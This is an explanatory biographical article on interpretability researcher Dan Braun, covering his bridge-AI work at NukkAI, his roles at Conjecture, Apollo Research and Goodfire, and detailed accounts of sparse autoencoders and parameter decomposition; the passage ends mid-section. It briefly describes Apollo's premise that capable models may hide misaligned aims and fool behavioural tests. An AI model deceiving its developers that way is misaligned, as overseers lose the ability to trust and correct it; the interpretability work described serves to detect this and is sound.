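# The career, research and public views of Dan Braun, interpretability researcher

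## Education, early work and the path from Conjecture to Goodfire

Dan Braun is an Australian research engineer who studies how neural networks work internally. He is a main author of research on sparse autoencoders, which pick out what a network represents while it runs, and on parameter decomposition, which splits the numbers that define a network into parts that a person can examine separately. He has done this research at Conjecture, Apollo Research and Goodfire, nearly always in a team and mostly with the same few people. He has also written short essays on AI security and the speed of safety research.

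Braun works in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out, step by step, how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A network's parameters are numbers set by training that define what it computes and stay the same for every input. Its activations are the internal numbers it produces while processing a particular input. Anyone with a copy of the network can read both, but nothing in it labels what the numbers represent. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) describe the field's ultimate goal as mapping parameters to algorithms that people can understand. They write that a major barrier is that nobody knows how best to divide a network into parts, because its neurons and layers do not generally match the separate steps of its computation.

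A feature is a property of the input, such as being in French or containing an unclosed bracket, that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations. Many neurons respond to several unrelated features. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network represents more features than it has neurons, using directions that overlap. A layer of 1,000 neurons can have only 1,000 directions at exact right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. If few features are present in any one input, the overlaps add only a little noise.

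### Mathematics, cards and sports models

According to his CV, which ends in January 2022, Braun studied mathematics at the University of Wollongong from 2011 to 2013 and graduated with distinction. One of his projects there covered a way to build an algebraic group from two smaller ones, and another covered operators on normed vector spaces.

Between 2009 and 2016, Braun played poker professionally, online and in person, and played bridge for several Australian junior teams. His best bridge results were first place in the under-21 Asia Pacific Championships in 2011 and ninth in the under-26 World Championships in 2016. In February 2017 he co-founded TCCS, a group that built models to predict sports results, and he led the small team that looked after its databases and software. Some of the models were still making money in early 2022.

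In June 2019 he joined NukkAI, a Paris company that used bridge to test AI systems that could explain their decisions. He was the lead developer of its training tool for bridge players. He also wrote a program that combined logical deduction with tree search to comment automatically on the play of the cards.

### Turning a bridge simulator into readable rules

Braun also did his first published work on explaining a model at NukkAI. *Construction and Elicitation of a Black Box Model* (Ventos, Braun and colleagues, 2020), on which he is the second of ten authors, describes an attempt to turn a program that makes a single bridge decision well into rules that a player could follow.

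In bridge, two partnerships begin each hand with an auction, competing to name a contract, which is a promise to win a certain number of tricks. Players measure a hand in points, counting four for an ace, three for a king, two for a queen and one for a jack. In the situation the team chose, West opens with four spades, which shows at least seven spades and at most ten points. North doubles, which shows a strong hand and raises the stakes, and East passes. South, North's partner, must either pass and defend against the doubled contract or bid a contract for their own side. The choice greatly affects the score, and experts have not agreed on a precise rule for it.

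The team first needed examples with correct answers. Experts wrote 17 rules for when West would open four spades and three for when North would double, and adjusted them after looking at sample deals. Of 70 million random deals, 10,007 satisfied both sets of rules. The team generated 1,000 such deals, then kept each South hand and redealt the other cards until it had 1,000 different deals for every South hand. A program called a double-dummy solver worked out how many tricks each side would take in every contract if all players could see all the cards.

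The team then used average scores to label each of South's hands. A hand was a "pass" if defending beat even the best contract picked separately for each deal, a standard that favors bidding. Otherwise, it was a "bid" if some single contract beat defending on average. The team dropped 39 hands that fit neither label, which left 961 hands, with 623 passes and 338 bids.

This simulation, the black box of the paper's title, gives an answer but no reason that a player could use at the table. To find reasons, the team used inductive logic programming, a family of methods that learn logical rules from examples and a human-supplied vocabulary. One program, Tilde, builds a decision tree, while another, Aleph, builds a set of separate rules. The table shows their results after learning from 810 hands, averaged over 50 random splits of the data. Always passing would have been right about 65% of the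 time.

| Vocabulary | Learner | Correct on unseen hands | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Tilde | 83.7% | 49 nodes |
| Trimmed | Tilde | 89.8% | 22 nodes |
| Trimmed | Aleph, quick search | 85.6% | 16 rules |
| Experts' | Tilde | 87.3% | 16 nodes |
| Experts' | Aleph, quick search | 83.5% | 6 rules |
| Experts' | Aleph, slow search | 88.2% | 20 rules |
| Plain card data | Random forest | 86.8% | 242 nodes in each of 100 trees |

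With the full vocabulary, Tilde's trees contained many tests so specific that they fitted little beyond the training hands. When the team removed the two terms responsible, the trees shrank by more than half and performed better. They also beat the random forest, a vote among 100 much larger trees that nobody could read, so in this case the team got legible trees without giving up accuracy.

A 15-node tree was still hard going for the bridge experts, though. They rewrote one by hand, dropping branches that rested on very few examples and merging overlapping ranges, and ended with five rules. South should bid:

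- with no spades at all;
- with six or more cards in another suit, or at least 16 points;
- with one spade, 6 to 15 points and suits split 5-4-3-1 or 5-5-2-1;
- with two spades, 7 to 15 points and a 5-5-2-1 split;
- with two spades, 11 to 15 points and a 5-4-2-2 split.

These five rules matched the simulator's answer on 90.6% of the 961 hands. That figure is not comparable with the table's figures for unseen hands, because it includes the hands the tree learned from. In the last step, the team limited the vocabulary to the terms in the experts' rules and ran both learners again. Once translated into plain language, the rules from Aleph's slower search were very close to the experts' own, differing mainly on borderline hands, such as those with 14 or 15 points.

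The team ended up with a good imitation of the simulator. The simulator reaches its answer by playing out a thousand deals, while the rules rely on counts of points and spades, and Ventos and colleagues judged the rules by how often the two agree. Mechanistic interpretability has a harder goal, because its explanation has to describe the computation that the network itself carries out. Six years later, in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) objected that a group of popular methods replace a network's layers with simpler functions of a different form, which makes it hard to relate the explanation to the parameters that carry out the computation. The bridge rules would have the same limitation, though nobody designed them to explain how the simulator works.

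### Arrival in AI safety

Braun says he has been familiar with effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good with limited resources, since 2016. His first listed AI safety project began in January 2021, the month he left NukkAI. It was part of AI Safety Camp, an online programme in which small teams do research part-time. Unlike his bridge work, the project examined the insides of neural networks. His team tried to find the mechanisms behind the behaviour of reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. Braun made visualisations and interactive panels, debugged networks and helped to design the experiments. He keeps the project's code pinned on his GitHub profile.

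He spent most of 2021 on an honours degree in computer science at the University of Sydney and finished with first-class honours and the University Medal. He came first of 405 students in natural language processing and second of 294 in deep learning. His thesis, *Getting to school on time*, was about reinforcement learning with goals written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for conditions that unfold over time, such as "reach the school, and never cross the river on the way". Braun's version added a fixed deadline.

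In January 2022 he went to the United States for a machine learning bootcamp run by Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. There he built the language models BERT and GPT-2 without ready-made network modules, and practised ways of spreading training across several processors.

### Conjecture, Apollo Research and Goodfire

Later that year Braun was working at Conjecture, a London AI safety company. The Org, a business directory, lists his title there as research engineer. His first listed forum post, from September 2022, is a joint post on interpreting networks through "polytopes", regions of input space. An interim report on using sparse autoencoders to undo superposition followed in December. Lee Sharkey, a research engineer at Conjecture, was working on the same problem, and the two have continued to publish together.

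Both were on the starting team of Apollo Research, which opened in London in May 2023. Apollo Research (2023) set out to test AI systems for deception, in which a model hides that it does not share its developers' aims. The founders expected that sufficiently capable models could fool any test of behaviour alone, so auditors would eventually have to look inside them. They also thought interpretability was not yet good enough to use on the most advanced models, so one group tested behaviour while the other did basic interpretability research.

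Apollo Research's launch post listed Braun as lead engineer. In a hiring post later in 2023, Apollo described its interpretability efforts as "spearheaded by" Lucius Bushnaq and Braun, "with guidance and advice from" Sharkey. The same post listed Sharkey, chief executive Marius Hobbhahn and chief operating officer Chris Akin as the organisation's leadership. So Braun kept an engineering title but shared the day-to-day direction of the research with Bushnaq, under Sharkey. According to The Org, his job also included security, which he later wrote about under his own name.

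Apollo Research (2024) reported that the interpretability team had published three papers by its first anniversary. Braun was first author of the one on training sparse autoencoders, which appeared at NeurIPS 2024, a major machine learning conference. ML Anthology's index of conference papers (*Braun, Dan*) also lists him as last author of a NeurIPS 2025 paper on SimpleStories, a project on generating synthetic text.

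Braun moved to Goodfire, an interpretability company in San Francisco, in the first half of 2025. In January he and colleagues published their first parameter decomposition paper from Apollo. By late June, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) listed all three at Goodfire, with a footnote that Braun and Bushnaq had done the work mainly at Apollo. Braun's title is now member of technical staff, which AI companies use for both researchers and engineers. The language model paper, dated April 2026 and posted to a preprint server in October, still lists him at Goodfire.

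Five collaborators come up again and again in this work:

- **Lee Sharkey** co-founded Apollo and was its chief strategy officer. He is now a principal investigator at Goodfire, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey*, a profile from a research training programme.
- **Lucius Bushnaq** joined Apollo at its launch as a research scientist, and is first author of the two later parameter decomposition papers.
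- **Stefan Heimersheim**, who has a doctorate in astronomy, was a core contributor to the first of those papers at Apollo. He went on to the research institute FAR.AI and then to Google DeepMind, as its profile *Stefan Heimersheim* records.
- **Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill**, an interpretability researcher at Apollo, co-wrote the 2024 paper on sparse autoencoders.
- **Oliver Clive-Griffin** works at Goodfire, and he and Braun are marked as equal contributors to the 2026 paper.

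Two other people are easy to mistake for Braun. Dan Balsam, a guest on The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, is Goodfire's chief technology officer. Daniel A. Braun is an academic who was not involved in this work.

Goodfire is a commercial company, while Apollo ran on donations at its start. Goodfire sells tools for inspecting and changing AI models, and also pays for basic research of the kind Braun does. In February 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The company reported in its announcement of the round, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, that it had used interpretability to halve a language model's hallucinations (confident false statements) and had found a new class of markers for Alzheimer's disease by studying the inside of a biological model.

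On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it would let four outside organisations examine its models from within, including Braun's current employer, Goodfire, and his former employer, Apollo. Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI to monitor and debug training runs. Their findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the help but thought Goodfire's part looked a lot like contract work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI had also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion,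 according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*, but Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down.

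## From sparse autoencoders to end-to-end training

Between 2022 and 2024, Braun and his colleagues looked for the basic units of a network mainly in its activations. The usual candidate was the direction that represents a feature, but their first paper on the question, written at Conjecture, proposed a different unit.

### Regions in place of directions

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey et al., 2022), on which Braun is the fifth of eleven authors, argued that neurons and directions both have faults as units for interpreting networks. One neuron in an image classifier, for example, responded to both dog noses and metal poles. The meaning of a direction can depend on scale. If a direction stood for the same feature everywhere, multiplying all of a layer's activations by the same number would strengthen the features without changing which ones were present.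 But when the team scaled up the activations from a picture of a cougar, the classifier labelled it a cheetah.

This happens because neurons switch on and off. A ReLU neuron, a common type, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. In the first layer, each such neuron is on for inputs on one side of a flat boundary and off for inputs on the other. Two neurons can divide a plane into four regions, one for each combination of on and off, and each additional neuron divides the plane more finely. Within each region, called a polytope, no neuron switches, so the whole network just multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed vector.

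The team labelled each polytope with a string of ones and zeros recording which neurons are on. Neighbouring polytopes differ in a single digit, so the network usually processes inputs from them similarly. The team proposed that a feature is a group of nearby polytopes.

The tests, on the image classifier InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2 small, gave mixed results. Inputs with similar strings usually shared a meaning, such as phrases for groups of patients in medical trials. But the directions found by a standard method also mostly had single meanings, which weakened the case against directions. Boundaries were packed more densely between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but grew in later layers, and it did not appear in an untrained network. When the team scaled the activations, the boundaries were densest at small scales,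 but many of the classifier's changes of answer came when the activations were enlarged. The team had expected those changes to come where the boundaries were dense.

Polytopes are also hard to use, because their number grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Black and colleagues were unsure whether the idea was worth the difficulty. They noted that clustering activations describes each one with a single entry from a long list, and that a better description would let several entries apply at once.

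### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives that kind of description. Sharkey, Braun and Beren Millidge tried one out in December 2022, in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. An SAE is a small second network. It takes the activations *a* from one layer, turns them into a list of coefficients *c*, and uses these to build an approximation *â* of the original activations:

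*c* = ReLU(*Wa* + *b*)

*â* = *Dc*

The first line is the encoder. In the second, *D* is the dictionary, whose columns are directions of length one. There are usually more columns than there are numbers in *a*, so the dictionary has room for features in superposition. The coefficients give the amount of each direction to add, and ReLU keeps them from going below zero. Training adjusts *W*, *b* and *D* to make this quantity as small as possible:

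‖*a* − *â*‖² + *α*‖*c*‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a chosen number *α* times the sum of the coefficients, and it pushes most coefficients to zero. The directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by making them longer and the coefficients smaller.

As a side effect, the penalty makes the SAE systematically underestimate the strength of features, which a reader later illustrated in the comments on the report. If a feature's true strength is 2 and *α* is 1, a coefficient of *x* gives a loss of (*x* − 2)² + *x*, which is lowest at *x* = 1.5.

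The training objective doesn't directly reward finding the features that a network uses. To test whether an SAE would find them anyway, the team made artificial activations by adding together a few directions chosen at random from a set with twice as many directions as dimensions. Some directions appeared more often than others, and some tended to appear together. The team then matched each true direction with the closest one in the SAE's dictionary and averaged the similarities.

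The SAE recovered the true directions almost completely, which slightly surprised the team. It did so across a nearly tenfold range of penalties and with dictionaries one to eight times as large as the true set. But when the penalty was too weak, the SAE could reconstruct the activations well and still miss the true directions.

### From artificial data to language models

Nobody knows the true features of a real network, so the team needed indirect signs that a dictionary was right. One was agreement between dictionaries of different sizes, since only dictionaries that had found the true features would be expected to match. Another was the appearance of dead entries, which never activate, once a dictionary had more entries than there were features. The team looked for these signs in a six-layer language model it had trained. Dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different features,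 and even the largest had no dead entries.

Conjecture reported "very weak, tentative evidence" that a model with a width of 256 had over 100,000 features. If so, extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training them. Sharkey later regretted publishing the figure because many people had read too much into it, and he strongly suspected that the sparse autoencoders had not been trained for long enough.

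In April 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge published *Minor sparse coding update*, which reported work from the previous January and February. They used a much smaller language model, with six layers and a width of only 16. This time, the pattern of agreement between dictionaries looked much more like the pattern for artificial data. That made it more plausible that the method worked on language models, but the evidence came from a model far too small to be useful.

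Stronger evidence came from larger projects. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) used the method in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, a project that Sharkey supervised. A team at Anthropic, which had been studying the same approach independently, extracted readable features from a one-layer language model. Sharkey guessed that the 2022 report had brought this research forward by 0.1 to 4 months. He also listed problems that SAEs had left unsolved, starting with his suspicion that they did not learn the features that mattered most to the network's computation.

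### Training on the network's output

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) addresses a problem with ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An ordinary SAE learns to reconstruct activations, so it uses dictionary features to represent any pattern that makes the activations vary, whether or not later layers use that pattern. The SAE may therefore describe the structure of the text more than the network's computation.

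For example, suppose a layer's activations are (1, 1), and later layers use only the first number. When that number is 1, the network gives "yes" a probability of 80% and "no" 20%. When it is 0, each gets 50%. If one dictionary reconstructs the activations as (1, 0) and another as (0, 1), both have a squared error of 1, but the first leaves the output unchanged while the second lowers the probability of "yes" from 80% to 50%.

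The team's solution was to put the SAE's approximation back into the network, run the remaining layers and compare the outputs. The comparison uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

KL(*ŷ*, *y*) = Σ *ŷᵢ* ln(*ŷᵢ* / *yᵢ*)

Here *yᵢ* is the original probability of the *i*-th possible answer and *ŷᵢ* is its probability with the SAE in place. In the example, the first dictionary scores 0 and the second scores 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22.

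The team compared three kinds of SAE. All had the same sparsity penalty, and the network's own parameters stayed fixed throughout:

- **Local** SAEs minimise the reconstruction error at their own layer, as in the 2022 report.
- **End-to-end** SAEs minimise the KL divergence between the outputs and ignore reconstruction.
- **Downstream** SAEs minimise the KL divergence plus the reconstruction error at all later layers, but not at their own.

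The main experiments used GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. The SAEs worked on its residual stream, a list of 768 numbers that each layer reads and adds to, and started with 46,080 dictionary entries. The table compares SAEs that worsened the model's predictions by roughly the same amount. The last column shows how much each SAE raised the model's prediction loss from its normal value of 3.139. A token is a word or part of a word.

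| Layer | Type of SAE | Features active per token | Features in use overall | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Local | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | End-to-end | 33.4 | 22,000 | 0.020 |
| 2 | Downstream | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
| 6 | Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 |
| 6 | End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.145 |
| 6 | Downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 |
| 10 | Local | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
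| 10 | End-to-end | 62.3 | 25,000 | 0.131 |
| 10 | Downstream | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

Both new types needed at most about half as many active features as local SAEs. The losses do not match exactly, which biases the comparison in favor of the downstream SAE at layer 10 and against it at layer 6. Comparing SAEs with equal numbers of active features avoids this problem. At layer 6, with between 50 and 300 features active, the loss increase from each new type was less than 45% of the increase from local SAEs. End-to-end SAEs also outperformed local ones on TinyStories-1M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, though the team ran fewer tests there.

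End-to-end training took two to three and a half times as long as local training. At layer 2, the time on one processor rose from under four hours to more than twelve. The extra computation does not seem to explain the gains, because local SAEs hardly improved with a larger dictionary or twice as much data.

Braun and colleagues also found that activations at layer 10 varied a great deal along one direction, which local SAEs reproduced faithfully and downstream SAEs mostly did not. Replacing the values along this direction with values from other text, at every token except the first, barely changed the output (the KL divergence was 0.01). This fitted their objection to local SAEs. In one region of a map of the two SAEs' features, the local SAE had 593 features pointing away from this direction, while the downstream SAE had two.

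To check whether the new features were readable, the team sampled about 200 from each SAE. One language model wrote an explanation of each feature from the five examples that activated it most, and another used the explanation to predict how strongly the feature would respond to 20 examples. Downstream and local SAEs with similar numbers of active features scored about the same. When the team instead compared SAEs with similar loss, downstream features scored higher at layers 2 and 6, with no clear difference at layer 10.

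These scores are weak evidence about what a network computes. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reported broadly similar SAE quality scores for trained language models and untrained models with random parameters. This supports the worry about structure in the data, and it means a readable feature may not be one the network has learned to use.

According to the paper's contributions statement, Braun led the analysis and the development of the team's software library, with significant contributions from Jordan Taylor and Goldowsky-Dill. Sharkey came up with end-to-end SAEs, designed most of the experiments, and drafted the paper with substantial input from Braun. Taylor led the readability tests, and Goldowsky-Dill led the analysis of the layer 10 direction.

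### The same output by a different route

An SAE trained only on the output can get that output right by feeding later layers activations that they would never normally receive. The 2024 team expected this and found signs of it. End-to-end SAEs reproduced the activations of later layers much worse than local SAEs did. Two end-to-end SAEs trained from different random starting points also learned quite different features, so many dictionaries could apparently produce the same output.

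The team introduced the downstream SAE to fix these problems. Its errors in later layers were close to those of a local SAE, and it learned similar features from different starting points. It also kept most of the gain in efficiency, so of the three SAEs, it most plausibly found features that the network uses.

In 2026 Braun's team returned to the problem with transcoders, which imitate what a layer does to its input instead of rebuilding its activations. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders end to end to replace a four-layer language model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. In some training runs, each transcoder received activations that contained the errors of earlier transcoders, and in others it received the original model's activations. The team then tested both kinds of transcoder on both kinds of input.

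The best transcoders increased the model's loss by 0.32 when trained and tested with the errors, and by 0.18 when trained and tested without them. When tested in the opposite condition, transcoders trained with the errors increased the loss by 1.6 to 2.2, and those trained without them increased it by 2.9 to 3.5. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that transcoders trained with the errors had learned to compensate for them as well as to imitate the layers. A set of transcoders trained this way can predict text well while misrepresenting what each layer does.

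End-to-end training also gave less reproducible results. On a scale where 1 means that two training runs found identical directions, single-layer transcoders scored 0.44 when trained end to end and 0.81 when trained to reconstruct activations. The team was unsure how much this matters, since a network may have many equally good decompositions, and the team's own parameter-based method scored only about 0.5.

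The result confirms that matching the output is not enough to show that an explanation follows the network's own steps. It does not carry over directly to the 2024 SAEs, because the team inserted those one at a time, leaving no earlier errors to compensate for, and trained the downstream type to match later activations as well.

### The turn towards parameters

In May 2024, the same month as the end-to-end paper, the Apollo team published two papers that began from a network's parameters. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel et al., 2024) builds on the fact that many different parameter settings can compute the same function. For instance, if a network multiplies its input by one number and then by another, doubling the first number and halving the second leaves the output unchanged. The team argued that this freedom, called degeneracy,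 hides a network's structure. Braun is the fourth of the paper's eight authors.

They proposed a way to count the parameters that matter. Let *V*(*ε*) be the volume of all parameter settings whose outputs differ from the original network's by less than *ε*, measured as an average squared difference. The effective number of parameters is then

*N*(*ε*) = 2*ε* · d/d*ε* log *V*(*ε*)

Suppose a network has two parameters, and the difference is the square of any change to the first and doesn't depend on the second. The first parameter can then move by up to √*ε* in either direction, so the volume grows in proportion to √*ε* and the formula correctly gives 1.

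The team identified three sources of this freedom: activations that are linear combinations of one another, gradients with the same redundancy, and ReLU neurons that switch on for the same inputs. They suggested that a description of the network should be easier to read if it ignored this freedom.

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) put a version of this into practice. The method describes each layer's activations using new directions. It drops directions along which the activations hardly vary, then uses gradients to drop those that hardly affect the next layer. It chooses the remaining directions so that each interacts with as few directions in the next layer as possible. Unlike SAEs, the method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions. Braun led the development of the current code, and he and Goldowsky-Dill scaled it up to language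 models.

The method worked well on small networks. In a simple image classifier, it isolated one direction that separated animals from vehicles. When the team set the value along this direction to what was typical for the correct category, the classifier's accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%. This is good evidence that they had interpreted the direction correctly.

In GPT-2 small, Bushnaq and colleagues could interpret the first four directions, which tracked a token's position in the text, but few of the others they examined. The directions were no easier to interpret than those from principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation. They concluded that the method had failed to achieve its goal on language models. They suspected that the assumption about the number of features was wrong, and planned a version that allowed for superposition.

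Parameter decomposition, which Braun and colleagues published the following January, does allow for it. They wrote that research on degeneracy had directly inspired the method. Earlier measures in that field counted the freedom in a network's parameters over a whole dataset, or over a part of it chosen in advance. The new method looks for directions in parameter space that are necessary for some inputs but not for others, and works out which inputs those are.

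## Splitting a network's parameters into separate mechanisms

Parameter decomposition treats all of a network's parameters as one long vector and writes it as a sum of parts, called components, that the network can use separately. Braun and colleagues illustrate the idea with a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The parameters involved may be spread across many neurons and several layers, but together they form one direction in parameter space, the space of all possible parameter settings. Removing that direction should change the network's output on inputs that require this fact and on no others. Researchers call this removal, whether complete or partial, ablation.

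The team required the components to be faithful, meaning that they add up to the original parameters. The network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each should be simple, spanning few directions and few layers. Without the simplicity requirement, the whole network could count as one component, which would be uninformative.

### The first method and its toy models

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) appeared in January 2025, with Braun as first-listed author. It runs the network on a batch of inputs and uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to each output. It then runs the network again using only the sum of the highest-scoring components as its parameters, and adjusts the components to bring the output closer to the original. Two further training terms keep the sum of all components close to the original parameters and penalise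 complicated components.

The team tested APD on three small networks whose correct components they thought they knew. The first has to recover five features after passing them through a two-dimensional layer, so it must store them in superposition. Its weight matrix has one column per feature, and a column matters only when its feature is present, so the correct components are the five columns. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, could find at most two components. APD found all five in almost exactly the right directions (an average similarity of 0.998 out of 1), but they were about 11% too short.

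The second network has 50 neurons and learns 100 functions of the form *y* = *x* + ReLU(*x*), one for each input. APD found a component for each function. Removing half of the components barely affected the output if the team kept those for the active inputs, but made it much worse otherwise. Some components also computed part of a second function. In the third network, which splits the 50 neurons between two layers, APD found components that spanned both layers, but more of them mixed two functions than in the second network.

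APD required too much compute for real models. Each component is as large as the network itself, so in the worst case the compute needed grows with the square of the number of parameters. The method also needed extensive tuning, including choosing in advance how many components to keep, which nobody would know for a real network.

According to the paper's contributions statement, Sharkey had the original idea of splitting parameters into sparsely used directions, and he and Bushnaq developed the core of the method together. Braun ran most of the experiments, did much of the analysis with Heimersheim, and wrote most of the results.

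### Rank-one pieces and random masks

Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which Bushnaq and colleagues published in June 2025, replaces APD's huge components with much smaller subcomponents. Each belongs to a single weight matrix *W* and has rank one, which means that it reads from one direction, *v*, and writes to one direction, *u*:

*W* ≈ *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + … + *u*ₙ*v*ₙᵀ

A matrix with 768 rows and 768 columns contains 589,824 numbers, but one of these subcomponents takes only 1,536. There can be more subcomponents than rows or columns, so the method can still handle superposition. However, a mechanism may consist of several subcomponents, which researchers then have to group together.

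SPD also drops the gradient estimates and the fixed number of components. Instead, small trained networks predict each subcomponent's causal importance *g*, a value from 0 to 1 for how much the original network needs it on a given input. During training, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask:

*m* = *g* + (1 − *g*)*r*

Here *r* is a random number between 0 and 1. If *g* is 1, the subcomponent stays intact. If *g* is 0, the mask can do anything from removing the subcomponent completely to leaving it unchanged, and if *g* is 0.95, the mask can weaken it by at most 5%. Training penalises high values of *g* but also requires the masked network to give the original output, so *g* should stay high only where the output depends on the subcomponent.

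SPD recovered the columns of the first toy model with almost no shrinkage. It also succeeded on two kinds of network where APD had failed. The first was the same toy model with an extra layer that passes its two-dimensional input through unchanged. SPD had 20 subcomponents available for that layer and used two, the minimum needed. The second had its neurons spread over three layers. Results for the multi-layer networks varied with the random starting point.

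SPD also contradicted one of APD's results. In the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions, APD had split the output matrix into about 100 components, one per function. SPD produced a single rank-50 component that the network used for every function. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that APD had been wrong, probably because the number of active components was badly chosen. They had been unsure of the right answer for this matrix beforehand, so the toy model was a weaker test than one with a fully known solution.

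Researchers also disagree about what this network does. In computation in superposition, a network computes more functions than it has neurons, which is possible because few of those functions are active at once. In the APD paper, Braun and colleagues suspected that their network depended less on this sparsity than the theory would predict. They could not determine whether it did, so they gave the phenomenon its own name, compressed computation. Jai Bhagat and colleagues, including Heimersheim, who had helped to design the network, argued more firmly in a 2025 post titled *Compressed computation is (probably) not computation in superposition*. The SPD paper refers readers to that post, but Bushnaq and colleagues also thought their results fitted theoretical predictions about computation in superposition better than APD's had. If Bhagat and colleagues are right, SPD may still have described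 this network correctly, but its success is weaker evidence that it could decompose a network that does compute in superposition.

### Removing parts in any combination

SPD's random masks test many combinations of ablations, which matters because the effects of different parts can cancel out. Suppose a network's output is 5 and two of its parts contribute +2 and −2. Removing both leaves the output at 5, but removing only the first gives 3 and removing only the second gives 7. A test that removed every supposedly unneeded part at once would wrongly treat both as unneeded. Under the stricter rule, an unneeded part must be removable alone, partly, or together with any other unneeded parts without changing the output, so both of these parts count as needed.

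In a more extreme case, a decomposition could pass the weaker test while revealing nothing about how the network works. For every training input, someone could invent a component that produces the right output on that input, and mark it as needed only there. One last component could make the components sum to the original parameters. The result would be a lookup table that reproduces every training output with one component at a time. The stricter rule excludes it, because switching on other inputs' components would ruin the output.

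A milder version of the problem is common in sparse autoencoders and transcoders. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones, so the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues checked their latest method for this by varying the number of available subcomponents eightfold. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. Transcoders used nearly all the entries they were given, and 57% of the entries in a small transcoder had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% for subcomponents. This is good evidence that the number of subcomponents reflects something about the network, although the low agreement between training runs showed that the method does not find exactly the same ones each time.

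### Worst-case masks on a language model

Random masks can miss rare combinations of parts whose removal does a lot of damage. For example, 100 supposedly unneeded parts might include 50 that each add 0.1 to the output and 50 that each subtract 0.1. Random masks typically shift the output by only about 0.3, because the effects mostly cancel out. Removing only the negative parts could shift it by 5.

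By November 2025, other researchers had applied SPD to one layer of GPT-2 small and to a small transformer trained on an artificial task. In the small transformer, it found induction heads, which continue patterns that appeared earlier in the text. But according to Bushnaq and colleagues, nobody using SPD had checked whether the worst choice of masks would ruin the output. When Bushnaq's team trained a decomposition without such a check, they could find masks that made the output worse than random guessing.

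Bushnaq and colleagues published adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) on Goodfire's website in May 2026. The method adds worst-case masks to the random ones. An optimiser searches for the masks that change the output most, and training adjusts the subcomponents so that these masks change it less. A subcomponent's causal importance limits how far the optimiser can weaken it.

The team did not want complete robustness, because a network with many overlapping circuits always contains some noise. As in the example with 100 parts, an optimiser tailoring its masks to a single input could add up that noise until it changed the answer. The team's evaluations therefore make the optimiser use the same masks for a whole batch of texts, so it has to find systematic faults.

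VPD also penalises subcomponents that the network needs too often. This penalty favours separating unrelated functions that could fit into a single rank-one subcomponent. The team had noticed this kind of merging in some earlier decompositions.

The team tried early versions on a small language model trained on SimpleStories, the 2025 dataset of short synthetic stories that Braun helped create. A two-layer model trained on these stories gave cleaner subcomponents than the main model, but its text was much less varied.

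The main model has four layers and 67 million parameters and was trained on the Pile, a large, varied collection of text. VPD decomposed the model's 24 internal weight matrices, but not the matrices that convert tokens to and from activations. Of the 38,912 available subcomponents, 9,972 stayed in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position in the text.

These numbers are small, but finding them required a large additional network to predict causal importance. That network has eight layers and a width of 2,048. Its listed dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. This does not make the subcomponents less accurate, but it gives an idea of how much compute the method would need for larger models.

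Bushnaq conceived the worst-case test and did much of the analysis, and Sharkey managed the project. Braun trained most of the language models that the team decomposed, and he and Clive-Griffin were equally responsible for the code. Braun was also one of the method's four main developers, tuned its settings with Bushnaq, and devised part of the procedure for updating the worst-case masks.

### How the model predicts "her"

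The team used VPD to examine how the model predicts "her" after "lost" in the sentence "The princess lost her crown". The original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The team kept the decomposition fixed and searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that still predicted "her".

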